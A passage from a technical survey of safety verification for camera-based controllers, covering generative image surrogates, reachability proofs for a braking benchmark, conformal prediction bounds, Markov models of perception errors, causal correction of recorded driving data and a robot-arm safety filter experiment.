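Two terms in the training loss make the network accurate where it matters for control. One penalises pixel errors, with more weight on pixels that affect the action. To find these pixels, Geng and colleagues cover small patches of an image one at a time and record how much the controller's output changes. The other penalises any difference between the controller's actions on the real and generated images.

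On a braking car and three simulated control tasks, the verifier's bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower with the deterministic model than with a cGAN. Part of this gain comes from a weaker guarantee, because the deterministic proof covers only one image for each state, while the cGAN proof covers a whole box of images. The gain in accuracy was sometimes small. In the braking task, the deterministic model's simulated runs deviated from the real ones by 4.45% of the state range, compared with 5.26% for the cGAN.

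Training on the controller's actions also makes the surrogate specific to one controller. When Geng and colleagues gave the action term in the loss a very large weight, the image error grew to between 2.8 and 10.8 times its original size, while the actions were hardly better than with a moderate weight. They conclude that such a model fits the controller rather than the camera. An engineer who retrains the controller would have to check the surrogate again.

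On average, the image generator and controller together caused 67% to 78% of the measured looseness in the reachable sets, depending on the task, and the dynamics caused the rest. For the largest starting boxes, the generator and controller's share was 83% to 96%.

A verifier that can't handle a set of starting states as a whole has to divide it. To choose which variable to split, Geng and colleagues halve the set along each variable in turn, simulate one run from each half, and compare the controller's actions along the two runs. They then split the variable with the largest difference. They compare whole runs because a single frame doesn't show a cart's speed, although the speed changes every later frame. A rule that chose the variable with the most effect on the current action would therefore never split the speed. For the pole on a cart, which has four state variables, their method left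 8.2% of the starting set undecided after 800 seconds, compared with 21.9% when they halved every variable. In a four-variable braking task, 56% remained undecided.

### A world model with a physical latent

Akinwande and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on stochastic world models, keep the latents but give them a physical meaning. In their colour version of the braking benchmark, z is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. A proof over this box covers a range of conditions that an engineer can name. Their network computes

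h₀ = W₀s + b₀

hₖ = ReLU(BN(ConvT(hₖ₋₁))) for k = 1, 2, 3

g(s, z) = tanh(FiLM(Conv(FiLM(h₃; z)); z))

The first line turns the state into 32 maps of 4 by 4 numbers. The three stages then each double the resolution with a transposed convolution (ConvT), reaching 32 by 32. After training, batch normalisation (BN) multiplies each map by one constant and adds another. A final convolution combines the last eight maps into a colour image.

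The sun enters only through feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM):

FiLM(h; z) = (1 + γ(z)) h + β(z)

where γ and β are linear functions of z with one value for each map. FiLM therefore brightens or dims whole maps, while the state determines the shapes in them. This keeps the obstacle in the right place, but it also limits what the sun can do. A low sun can't cast a shadow whose shape is missing from all eight maps.

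Most of these operations are easy to bound, but FiLM multiplies two uncertain quantities, γ and h. The standard solution, the McCormick relaxation, follows from the fact that a product of two nonnegative numbers is nonnegative. If γ is at least a and h is at least b, then (γ − a)(h − b) ≥ 0, and therefore

γh ≥ ah + bγ − ab

The right-hand side is linear in γ and h, as the verifier requires. The other combinations of upper and lower limits give three similar bounds.

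Akinwande and colleagues trained the colour model on part of a set of 13,056 frames from 240 simulated drives in one virtual town. Unlike Geng and colleagues, they fitted it to the images alone, without using the controller. The model has 28,591 parameters, and training took about 30 seconds on an Nvidia H100 data-centre processor.

The model's root-mean-square pixel error was 0.118, on a scale from 0 to 1, on frames from drives it had not seen. The colour generator of Cai and colleagues, with 3.86 million parameters, had an error of 0.191. This comparison may favour the new model, because the test frames come from the same set of drives as its training data. The older generator's training data is unpublished and may show other scenes. The taxiing comparison is fairer, because both types of model used the same published runway images. The error there was 0.032 for the largest world model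 and 0.041 for both GANs.

### Verification of 10,000 starting cells

Akinwande and colleagues applied a new verification procedure to the braking benchmark. It combines several analyses and starts with the cheapest.

**Falsification** looks for crashes by simulating at least 5,000 random combinations of starting state and latents for each cell. The software reruns any crash with higher numerical precision to confirm it. One confirmed crash marks the whole cell as unsafe, even if most of its states are safe.

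Forward analysis bounds the possible images, actions and next states at each step. It succeeds if the highest possible speed reaches zero while the lowest possible distance is still positive. If it fails, the software adjusts the slopes of its linear bounds and divides the cell into a grid of up to 6 by 6 pieces, or up to 12 by 12 for three of the greyscale cells.

**Symbolic analysis** chains several steps before computing bounds, as Cai and colleagues did.

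**Backward analysis** starts from the collision states and encloses all states that could lead to them in the remaining time. If this enclosure and the forward enclosure don't overlap at one or more intermediate steps, the cell is safe. For example, once the car has slowed to 5 m/s with 20 m left, it will stop in time without further braking, so the verifier needn't analyse any later images.

The first two rows below use the greyscale cGAN of Cai and colleagues, and the third uses the colour world model.

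| System and method | Verified | Falsified | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, three chained steps | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale, combined procedure | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, combined procedure | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Forward analysis verified 2,208 greyscale cells, tighter bounds and smaller pieces verified another 551, symbolic analysis verified 3, and backward analysis verified 3,774. Almost all the computing time was spent on the cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided. For the colour system, the software had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing them would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours.

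Many of these cells are easy, because the benchmark's car slows down even when it doesn't brake. The equations of motion show that the car stops in time without braking from about 3,780 cells, so no camera or controller can cause a crash from them. Another 3,310 or so contain at least one starting state that is too close and fast for even immediate full braking to prevent a crash. The controller's use of the images therefore affects the result in only about 2,900 cells.

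The greyscale result is still impressive in these 2,900 cells. The procedure proved about 2,760 of them safe and found crashes in about 150, so this controller brakes almost as well as is physically possible, at least on the generated images. The older method's result of 2,669 cells looks weaker, since 3,780 cells need no camera model. All 2,669 may be among those 3,780, because backward analysis decides every one of the 2,669, and the total number of cells it decides is almost exactly the number that need no braking.

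Akinwande and colleagues describe the colour result as resolving over 80% of the state space. But if the verified cells include all the easy ones, the procedure has proved about 900 of the 2,900 difficult cells safe, found crashes in about 190, and left more than 60% undecided.

A falsified cell shows only that the surrogate system can crash. The real car may be safe when it starts in that cell if its camera never produces the image that caused the crash. Rounding errors in the bounding software could also affect the results for verified cells, and Akinwande and colleagues don't claim that their bounds account for these errors.

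### Attention layers and network size

The perception network in the original colour benchmark uses attention, an operation that combines information from distant parts of an image. The problem didn't fit into an H100's memory with the original colour generator. Akinwande and colleagues therefore used their own world model and a convolutional perception network for the colour result, and separately compared three perception networks. They gave each network about 10 GPU-hours, starting with a block of 100 cells from which the car has to brake.

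| Perception network | Parameters | Mean distance error | Cells verified | Minutes per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 0.384 m | 120 | 5 |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 0.383 m | 55 | 11 |
| Original, with attention | 1.73 million | 0.166 m | 10 | 58 |

The two small networks are equally accurate, but verifying a cell takes twice as long with the one that uses attention. The original network is more than twice as accurate and would probably be the safest on the road, but verifying a cell takes about twelve times as long with it as with the convolutional network.

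All of these networks are tiny compared with recent robot policies. The renderer, convolutional perception network and braking controller in the colour result together have about 250,000 parameters. OpenVLA, an openly released robot policy from 2024, has about 7 billion, or 28,000 times as many.

### When a proof carries over to the real camera

Everything so far concerns generated images. Ma and colleagues state an assumption under which a proof also covers the real camera h:

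for every state s and every condition ω, some z in Z satisfies ‖h(s, ω) − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε

In words, every real image lies within a distance ε of an image that the surrogate can generate for the same state. The distance could be the largest difference in any pixel, for example. The proof must then cover the generated images and everything within ε of them:

Ŝ(t+1) = { f(s, π(o)) : s in Ŝ(t), ‖o − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε for some z in Z }

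Let S(t) be the set of states that the real system can reach after t steps. Ma and colleagues prove by induction that S(t) is always contained in Ŝ(t). At t = 0, both sets contain only the initial state. Suppose the containment holds at time t, and take any state in S(t+1). The system reached it from some s in S(t) after receiving a real image o = h(s, ω). Since S(t) is contained in Ŝ(t), s is also in Ŝ(t). By the assumption, o is within ε of g(s, z) for some z, so it is one of the images that the proof allows in state s. The next state f(s, π(o)) is therefore in Ŝ(t+1). If Ŝ(t) contains no unsafe states, the real system cannot be in an unsafe state after t steps.

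According to the printed proof, o is itself a generated image, which would be true only for ε = 0. The version above corrects this, and the theorem still holds.

The surrogate may also generate images that no camera would produce, which makes the proof harder but not invalid. Failing to generate an image that the real camera can produce is more serious, because the proof then does not cover the controller's behavior on that image.

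Allowing for ε takes a lot of computation, because every pixel can then vary independently and the verifier must again handle hundreds or thousands of uncertain inputs. Ma and colleagues report no value of ε for their experiments. The proofs by Katz, Cai, Akinwande and their colleagues cover only generated images, which amounts to assuming ε = 0.

A realistic value of ε may be large. The colour world model's root-mean-square error was 0.118, and the largest pixel error in an image is at least as big as its root-mean-square error. Unless a different sun height gives a closer match, ε would have to be at least 0.118 per pixel, about twelve times the change that Wang and colleagues allowed for the digit classifier described in the previous section.

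### Why a finite set of images can't establish the assumption

Katz and colleagues measured how well their generator covered real images. For each training image, they used a verifier to find the closest image that the generator can produce in the same state. A distance of 1 is equivalent to changing one pixel from white to black. The assumption requires ε to bound this distance in every state and condition, but they measured it only on a finite sample of images.

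The largest distance in a sample is only a lower bound on ε, because the next image might contain a fresh skid mark or a reflection that the generator can't reproduce. If one image in 10,000 exceeds the limit, a random sample of 10,000 images has a 37% chance of containing none of them. A camera that records 20 frames a second would capture one about every eight minutes on average.

If we know how fast a smooth function can change, we can often bound its values between sample points. For h, this would require a limit on how fast it changes with the state and the conditions, which is another unproved assumption about the camera. It would also require a list of all the conditions, so that the samples could cover them evenly. No such list exists for ω, which stands for everything that can affect the image.

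A random sample can support the weaker statement that new images from the same source are rarely further than ε from a generated one. The worst-case proof can't use this statement directly, because it requires every image to be within ε of a generated one. A later section explains probabilistic guarantees like this one, including conformal prediction.

### Sampling the starting states

Even with a small surrogate, proving safety for all starting states at once is often too hard. Ma and colleagues instead use what they call semi-probabilistic verification, which samples the starting states but still requires safety for the worst z at every step. They treat the two differently because engineers can collect typical starting states from driving data, while the distribution of visual conditions is much harder to describe or sample.

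The resulting lower bound on the probability of safety, given in the first section, is V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)), for V passes among N sampled starts and confidence 1 − δ. The proof treats each start as an independent trial that passes with an unknown probability a. By Hoeffding's inequality, V/N differs from a by η or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2Nη²). Setting this probability bound equal to δ and solving for η gives the square-root term. By the containment result, every start that passes is also safe with the real camera, so the real probability of safety is at least a.

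If all 1,000 starts pass and the engineer wants 99% confidence, the square-root term is 0.0515, so at least 94.8% of starts are safe. When every start passes, a simpler calculation gives a stronger bound. If a is the fraction of starts that are safe, the probability that all 1,000 pass is a to the power 1,000, which is below 1% unless a is at least 0.9954. The engineer can therefore claim, with the same confidence, that at least 99.5% of starts are safe.

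Neither figure indicates where the remaining unsafe starts are. They could all lie near the edge of the lane, in which case a driver who often starts there would face a much higher risk. The guarantee also holds only for starts drawn from the same distribution as the sample.

Ma and colleagues also train controllers to pass this test. They start with a network that imitates a conventional controller, then train it further with penalties for departing from the original actions and for wide verifier bounds on the vehicle's distance from the lane centre. They focus this further training on starting states that are hard to verify and gradually lengthen the horizon K.

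They tested the method on aircraft taxiing in a flight simulator, lane following in a driving simulator, and a physical one-tenth-scale car in a miniature city. The generators produced greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels from the state and ten latent variables, each between −1 and 1. They trained one generator for each simulator on 20,000 images, then adapted the driving generator to the physical car using 400 images whose states they had labelled by hand.

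In all three settings, the training method gave a higher guaranteed probability of safety than three existing safe-learning methods. Its rewards were generally similar to those of the reinforcement-learning controllers, so the gain in provable safety did not make the driving much worse.

The physical test shows that the training method also works with real camera images, but it is weak evidence for the containment assumption. All 400 images come from one miniature city, and any mistake in a hand label pairs an image with the wrong state. A successful drive does not confirm the assumption either, because the controller may also work on images that the generator could not have produced.

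## Guarantees estimated from samples

When nobody can justify an error bound in advance, engineers can calculate one from recorded errors or estimate the probability of each perception mistake. The resulting safety claims hold with a stated probability, and only for runs that resemble the recorded ones.

### Conformal prediction

Suppose an engineer has recorded the size of the braking car's distance error on 99 separate occasions and wants a bound that the next error exceeds at most 10% of the time. The engineer sorts the 99 errors and takes the 90th smallest as the bound.

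If the next error comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 errors. It stays within the bound if it is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90%.

In general, with N recorded errors sorted from smallest to largest and a permitted failure rate α, the bound is the error in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Statisticians call this method conformal prediction. It assumes only that the recorded errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Unlike some of the certificates in an earlier section, it does not require the engineer to justify the shape of the error distribution's tail.

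The 90% is an average over all the sets of 99 errors the engineer might have recorded. The share of future errors that fall within the bound varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

Guaranteeing a very small failure rate takes a lot of data. When the N recorded errors are sorted from smallest to largest, the bound's position can't be higher than N, so a failure rate of α requires N to be at least 1/α − 1. For a failure rate of one in a million, the engineer needs at least 999,999 recorded errors, and with exactly that many the bound is the largest of them.

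### Scoring whole runs

A braking run has 238 steps, and the proof requires the error bound to hold at every step. The simplest approach is to calculate a separate bound for each step and divide the permitted failure rate among them. For a total of 5%, each step is allowed a failure probability of 0.05/238, or about 0.02%. A finite bound then requires at least 4,759 recorded errors for each step. With 1,000 recorded runs, the bound would have to be the 1,001st smallest of 1,000 errors, which does not exist.

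The alternative is to score each run by its largest error and apply conformal prediction to the scores. With 99 recorded runs, the 90th smallest score is a bound that holds throughout a new run with 90% probability. Only 19 runs are enough for a bound with a 5% failure rate. The runs must be exchangeable, but the errors within a run can depend on each other in any way.

Whole-run scores can also give a tighter bound when data are unlimited. Suppose the distance error is constant within each run and Gaussian across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The 5% bound on whole runs is then 0.98 m. Dividing the 5% among 238 steps gives a bound of 1.85 m, because this method counts the same bad run 238 times. If the errors were independent from step to step, the two bounds would be almost equal.

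Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most one in a million for whole runs requires at least 999,999 calibration runs. At 11.9 s each, these runs would take 138 days of continuous braking, all with the same controller. Semi-probabilistic verification, from the previous section, samples only the starting states and assumes the worst image at every step. Here the images are sampled too, so the guarantee covers only the visual conditions in the recorded runs, in the same proportions.

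### Error bounds that depend on the state

When the score is a run's largest error, one difficult moment sets the bound for the whole run. Cleaveland and colleagues (2024) reduced this effect by giving each time step its own weight, which allows a tight bound at easy times and a loose one at difficult times. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, argue that perception errors often depend more on the state than on the time. For example, a car's laser range sensor (LiDAR) may give confusing readings near a corner, no matter when the car gets there.

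One method divides the state space into regions and splits the permitted failure rate α among them, giving region i a rate αᵢ. In each region, a run's score is its largest error there. Conformal prediction then gives region i a bound ηᵢ, which a new run exceeds in that region with probability at most αᵢ. The probability of exceeding any of the bounds is at most the sum of these rates, α. A reachable-set calculation then allows errors up to ηᵢ wherever the state could be in region i, and the whole run stays inside the computed sets with probability at least 1 − α.

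A genetic algorithm chooses the boundaries between regions by repeatedly combining and altering the best of many random candidates. It uses a set of runs separate from the calibration runs, because boundaries fitted to the calibration runs would make the errors in those runs look smaller than those in a new run.

Geng and colleagues tested the method on two systems with a target of 95%. In Mountain Car, a standard simulated task, a car with a weak engine has to build up momentum between two hills to reach the top of one. A network estimates the car's position from a blurred greyscale image, and a second network sets the thrust. Of 4,000 recorded runs with 90 steps each, they used 500 to determine the regions, 1,500 to determine the bounds, and 2,000 to test the result.

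The second system is a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner between walls in 50 steps, or 5 s. A network and a particle filter use 21 LiDAR distances to estimate how far the car is from its intended path, and the controller always steers 15 degrees left or right. Here 1,000 runs were used to determine the regions and another 1,000 to determine the bounds.

In the table below, coverage is the share of test runs in which every error stayed within the bounds. Reachable set size is the total over all steps, in units of position for Mountain Car.

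| System and bounds | Size of reachable sets | Coverage | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, 7 regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 h |
| Mountain Car, best bounds by time | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 h |
| Racing car, 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 h |
| Racing car, best bounds by time | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 h |

For Mountain Car, the reachable sets were 21% smaller, but the calculation took five times as long, because when a set crosses a boundary between regions, the software has to analyse each part separately. With two or three regions, however, the sets were larger than with the best bounds by time.

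The gain for the racing car was small. The reachable area shrank by half a percent, and the guaranteed distance from the wall rose by about 1 cm, to 21 cm. Coverage exceeds the target partly because summing the failure rates overstates the risk when the same runs exceed the bound in several regions.

Most of the computing time for the racing car comes from its controller. Because the controller switches abruptly between left and right, the software has to follow both possibilities whenever the estimate could have either sign. It merges similar branches to limit their number. With at most 25 branches per step, the calculation took 49 hours but guaranteed a distance of only 9 cm from the wall.

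### Conformal shields

Conformal prediction also works for a network that sorts images into a finite number of states. The calibrated network returns a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) builds a shield from these sets. This shield doesn't need a list of the states that could produce each image, as a shield on belief supports does. The cooking experiments in the next section use a similar calibration.

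Scarbro and colleagues first compute a shield for an agent that knows its state exactly. For each state and action, they find the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve over a fixed number of further steps, five in their experiment. The shield permits the action if this probability is at most λ. At run time, the conformal shield permits an action only if the first shield permits it in every state in the predicted set. When no action is permitted, which can happen if the set includes both edges of the taxiway, they call the agent stuck.

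In one study of aircraft taxiing, a small simulated robot with a camera stands in for the aircraft. The study divides the robot's position into five ranges and its heading into three, giving 15 states. Of 5,500 images, 60% were used to train the network, 15% to calibrate it, and another 15% to measure how often it predicts each set of states. A model checker, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in a finite model, then used these frequencies to compute how likely each outcome is for runs of up to 30 steps.

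Raising the coverage of the predicted sets from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway, but it also made the sets larger, so the robot got stuck more often. The robot completed its run more often at 95% than a robot whose shield used a single estimate, but less often at the higher settings. Some of the safety improvement at those settings came from runs in which the robot got stuck before it could fail.

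Scarbro and colleagues prove a bound for whole runs only under exact perception. If the agent never gets stuck, its probability of failing within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 0.1, the strictest value they tested, the bound over 30 steps is 96%, so it hardly constrains the risk. They leave the proof for imperfect perception to future work.

The coverage is also an average over all states, so the misses could all occur near the edge of the taxiway, like the unsafe starting states in the previous section.

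### Markov models of perception mistakes

The model checker in that experiment uses a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network reports each state for each true state. Scarbro and colleagues took this approach from two earlier projects. DeepDECS, by Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), uses models of perception mistakes to build controllers and incorporates the results of verifying the network. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) applied confusion matrices to aircraft taxiing and added run-time checks on the network.

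Suppose 100 images from the left side of a taxiway produce 90 reports of "left", 8 of "centre" and 2 of "right". The controller steers right after "left", goes straight after "centre" and steers left after "right". From the left side, the aircraft therefore returns to the centre with probability 0.90, stays on the left with probability 0.08 and leaves the taxiway with probability 0.02. These numbers form one row of the transition matrix of a Markov chain, which describes the closed loop without images. The probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway before it returns to the centre is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.90), or about 2.2%.

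The chain treats mistakes at different steps as independent, given the state. As with the braking errors in an earlier section, this understates the risk if one cause, such as a patch of glare, produces several mistakes in a row.

Probabilities estimated from counts are also uncertain. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao et al., 2025) therefore replaces each estimated probability with a Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for counts. For 2 mistakes in 100 images, the 95% interval runs from 0.24% to 7.0%. The result is an interval Markov decision process, one of the uncertain MDPs mentioned earlier, and the model checker finds the worst case within the intervals. In the taxiway example, the risk rises from 2.2% to a worst case of about 7.9%.

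### Confidence in the model and safety within it

Peper and colleagues state that, with confidence 1 − α, a run succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − β. The success probability refers to future runs and the random perception errors in them. The confidence refers to the recorded data, meaning that if someone repeated the data collection many times, a share of at least 1 − α of the resulting models would contain the real system.

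Multiplying the confidence in the model by the probability of safety within it gives a lower bound on the probability that the next run is safe. With 95% confidence and 99% safety, that probability is at least 94%. Raising this guarantee above 95% requires more data, even if the controller is 99.9999% safe within the model.

In the main experiment, a simulated agent moves through a 12-by-12-unit square. It has to come within 2 units of a goal in 100 steps without hitting the barriers along two sides, and it has only noisy estimates of the goal's position. Peper and colleagues divided the square into 576 cells and recorded 200 estimates in each. From the starting corner, the model guarantees at least a 69% probability of success, with 95% confidence. The agent succeeded in every run across four sets of 1,000, so the guarantee is very cautious. It is also sensitive to cell size. In a separate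 comparison, the guaranteed probability was 3.6% with cells one unit wide and 99.98% with cells half a unit wide, although the 69% in the main experiment also came from half-unit cells.

The printed algorithm divides α among the possible estimates within a cell, but not among the 576 cells. Each cell can have up to a 5% chance of containing a wrong interval, so up to 29 cells may contain one on average, and the confidence in the whole model can be far below 95%. The algorithm also creates intervals only for estimates that occurred at least once in a cell. An estimate with a probability of 1% has a 13% chance of not occurring in 200 samples, and if the model then assigns it zero probability, the proof doesn't cover it.

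Peper and colleagues also applied the method to Mountain Car with camera images. The model guarantees a 99.9% chance of reaching the goal from two starting states. An ordinary run starts at rest in the valley, but in both of these states the car is already climbing the final hill near its top speed and needs only about three or four more steps.

### Checking the intervals in a new environment

A vehicle may later operate under conditions that differ from those in the recorded data. Peper and colleagues collect new runs under the new conditions and estimate whether the old model still applies. In each cell, they first treat all distributions of the perception estimates as equally likely, then update this belief with the new counts. They draw many distributions from the updated belief, and their confidence that the model is still valid in that cell is the share of these distributions that lies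 inside the old intervals.

Peper and colleagues summarise the confidence across cells by its median, because cells with few new data points would otherwise dominate the result. However, their theorem for a new environment requires the whole model to be valid, and confidence in the whole model can't be higher than confidence in the least certain cell. The median can be 70% even if there is almost no confidence in nearly half the cells.

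In the goal-reaching task, four datasets from the original environment gave median confidences between 65% and 78%, while ten datasets from altered environments all gave medians of zero. In the altered environments, a constant error shifted the estimates by at least 2.45 units, more than the target's radius, and between 2.5% and 50.5% of runs succeeded. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because their data didn't show whether the altered system was still inside the model. The test therefore detects large changes, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would detect small ones.

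The combined claim is weak even in the original environment. In the model used for this comparison, the agent's probability of success is guaranteed to be at least 58%. If we treat the median as the confidence in the whole model, multiplying it by 58% gives between 38% and 45%, although the agent succeeded in every test run.

### When the recorded driver knew more than the controller

Recorded data can mislead even if there are millions of runs and the environment never changes. Suppose a pedestrian is hidden behind a parked bus in 10% of cases, and driving fast past a hidden pedestrian always causes a crash. A human driver can see the pedestrian's feet under the bus and drives fast only when nobody is there. The recorded data then contain many fast drives, none of which ends in a crash, but a controller that can't see the feet and always drives fast would crash in 10% of cases.

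In a million recorded drives, about 900,000 are fast. A Clopper-Pearson interval for the crash rate at speed would run from zero to about 0.0004%. This excludes the true value of 10%, and more data would make the interval even narrower.

Jing and Nakahira give formulas for the two crash rates. Let x be the visible state, w the latent variable and π_b(u | x, w) the probability that the recorded driver chooses action u. In the recorded, or offline, data, the next state x′ has the probability

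P_offline(x′ | x, u) = Σ_w P(w | x) π_b(u | x, w) P(x′ | x, u, w) / Σ_w P(w | x) π_b(u | x, w)

When a controller that can't observe w chooses the action, the online probability is

P_online(x′ | x, u) = Σ_w P(w | x) P(x′ | x, u, w)

For a crash at high speed, the offline formula gives (0.1 × 0 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 × 0) / (0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1) = 0, while the online formula gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. Even if the driver fails to notice 1% of the pedestrians and drives fast in those cases, the recorded crash rate at high speed is 0.11%, about 90 times too low. The two formulas agree if the driver's choice doesn't depend on w, because π_b then cancels.

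The remedy that Jing and Nakahira describe, front-door adjustment, comes from the theory of causal inference. It uses a mediator m, a recorded variable through which the action has its whole effect. In the bus example, the action could be the speed that the driver requests and the mediator the speed that the car actually reaches. In a given visible state x, the adjusted probability is

P_online(x′ | x, u) = Σ_m P(m | x, u) Σ_u′ P(u′ | x) P(x′ | x, u′, m)

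where all the probabilities on the right come from the recorded data. The formula first asks how often request u leads to each actual speed. It then averages the outcome at that speed over all the requests that drivers made, which removes the link between their choice and the pedestrian.

Suppose the car reaches the requested speed 95% of the time and otherwise, for mechanical reasons, travels at the other speed. The driver requests high speed in the 90% of cases with no pedestrian and low speed in the other 10%. A car that goes fast after a high request never crashes, and one that goes fast after a low request always does. The adjusted crash rate for a high request is 0.95 × (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.095. This is correct, because a controller that always requests high speed gets it 95% of the time and meets a pedestrian in 10% of those cases.

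The correction relies entirely on the 0.5% of recorded cases in which the driver requested low speed but the car went fast. If the car always went at the requested speed, the formula would have no such cases to average.

The method also requires three causal assumptions. The action must affect the next state only through the mediator. No hidden variable may influence both the action and the mediator, so the speed fault can't be more common when a pedestrian is there. Given the visible state and the action, no hidden variable may influence both the mediator and the next state. The recorded data alone can't generally confirm these assumptions. Jing and Nakahira mention other causal methods, which use different recorded variables and need different assumptions.

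The safety certificate uses the corrected data to estimate Q(x, u), the probability that the vehicle stays safe until the end of the episode if it takes action u now and then follows a reference policy. The controller may take only actions whose Q is at least the average Q of the reference policy's actions. At least one action always qualifies, because the highest Q can't be below the average.

In the driving simulation from an earlier section, the recorded driver sees how slippery the road is and brakes harder on slippery stretches, but the data don't include the slipperiness. Jing and Nakahira gave their controller unbiased values of Q, while the competing controller had to use the biased offline probabilities. The simulation therefore shows how biased data can harm a controller, but it doesn't test whether front-door adjustment can correct the bias.

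### When the new runs differ from the recorded ones

The guarantees from conformal prediction require the new runs to come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. None of the experiments above tests a conformal bound after a change in that distribution. Geng and colleagues describe the blur in their Mountain Car images as a distribution shift, and they did train the perception network without it. But the calibration runs contain the same blur as the test runs, so the bounds already account for it.

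Some changes in conditions weaken the guarantee only by a limited amount. Suppose a share ρ of the new runs takes place in conditions that never occurred during calibration, such as snow, and the rest match the calibration runs. In the worst case, every run in snow exceeds the bound, and the guaranteed probability falls from 1 − α to (1 − ρ)(1 − α). With a 95% bound and snow in 10% of runs, it falls to 85.5%. The engineer has to know how often it snows and can't estimate this from the calibration data.

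The controller can also cause a shift, even when the road, weather and camera stay the same, because its actions determine which states the vehicle visits. Suppose an error bound holds for 99% of images taken near the centreline and 60% of those taken near the edge. The bound holds for 95.1% of all images if the controller keeps the vehicle near the centreline 90% of the time and near the edge otherwise, but for only 79.5% if the vehicle spends equal time in each region. An engineer who retunes the controller after a failed proof therefore has to record new calibration runs.

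Geng and colleagues avoid this problem by recording runs with the same controller that they verify. Separate bounds for each region may also hold for some other routes, as long as the errors depend only on the state. But the score is the largest error during a run's time in the region, so the error has more chances to exceed the bound if a controller keeps the system there longer.

A conformal shield is meant to change the agent's behaviour, so it also changes the distribution of states the agent visits. Scarbro and colleagues calibrated their network on images from random positions along the taxiway, but the shielded robot visits some positions much more often than others. They propose running the shielded robot, collecting new images, recalibrating the network and building a new shield, then repeating the process. Each new shield changes the distribution again, and they leave open whether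 repeating the process would eventually establish the guarantee.

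## Laboratory experiments with missing information

All the guarantees so far depend on an assumption about the observations, such as an error bound, a camera model or a set of recorded runs. In a laboratory, researchers can withhold one piece of information from the controller, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the controller still works.

*What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies missing information in experiments with a robot arm. It distinguishes an estimation gap, in which the controller can't tell whether the situation is unsafe now, from a prediction gap, in which the controller can recognise a failure but can't foresee it. A colour camera leaves an estimation gap when the danger depends on the temperature of a pan of wax. It leaves a prediction gap when the danger is spilling rice from an opaque bottle, because the image shows rice on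 the table after a spill but doesn't show beforehand whether the bottle contains any.

### A safety filter that works on images

The wax experiment tests a latent safety filter, a method that Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) developed for hazards that are hard to describe with equations, such as spilling the contents of a bag. A world model compresses the images into a vector z and predicts how each action changes it. The word "latent" here refers to this vector and not to unmeasured variables. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on labelled examples, gives a positive number for safe situations and a negative one for failures. The filter then solves

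V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

where z′ is the predicted vector after action a, and γ is just below 1. V(z) is roughly the lowest value of ℓ that the robot will meet if it takes the best available actions from now on. While V stays above a small threshold, the filter lets the ordinary controller act. Otherwise, a fallback policy takes over and chooses the actions with the highest V.

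This resembles the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation in an earlier section, but a learned classifier replaces the known safety margin, and the world model predicts the future states. A danger that never appears in the images can therefore be missing from the whole calculation.

Kim and colleagues first show the effect in a simulation of a vehicle that heats up on a hot plate and cools down elsewhere. Infrared images always show its temperature, but in colour images it looks burnt only after it has left the plate. With both kinds of image, the filter drives the vehicle off the plate before it overheats. With colour images alone, the filter's fallback policy keeps the vehicle on the plate and lets it overheat. The vehicle looks safe in colour images while it stays there, so ℓ stays positive, whereas leaving can lead to an image of a burnt vehicle.

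### The wax experiment

In the physical version, the arm holds a pan of wax over a hot plate and has to lift it before the wax overheats. Kim and colleagues trained the world models on 180 recordings in which a person moved the arm up and down by remote control. They labelled the wax as overheated when its average brightness in the infrared image exceeded 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The experiment compared three filters in 20 trials each. One used only colour images, and one used colour and infrared images. The third received only colour images but had learned during training to predict the infrared image as well. In every trial, the ordinary controller only held the pan in place, so a safe outcome depended on the filter.

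| Filter | Pan lifted | 95% confidence interval | Infrared brightness when the filter took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 3 of 20 | 4% to 39% | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Colour and infrared | 20 of 20 | 80% to 100% | 0.70 ± 0.07 |
| Colour, trained to predict infrared | 20 of 20 | 80% to 100% | 0.52 ± 0.21 |

The colour filter took over at an average brightness of 0.59, well below the limit, but its fallback policy left the pan on the hot plate in 85% of the trials. A timely warning helps little if the fallback policy has not learned which action removes the danger.

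A trial ended when the robot lifted the pan or when the filter's own classifier reported a failure. A classifier that uses only colour images may report a failure too early or too late, so the 85% is not a measured rate of overheating. For the same reason, lifting the pan in all 20 trials with the third filter doesn't prove that the wax stayed below the limit every time.

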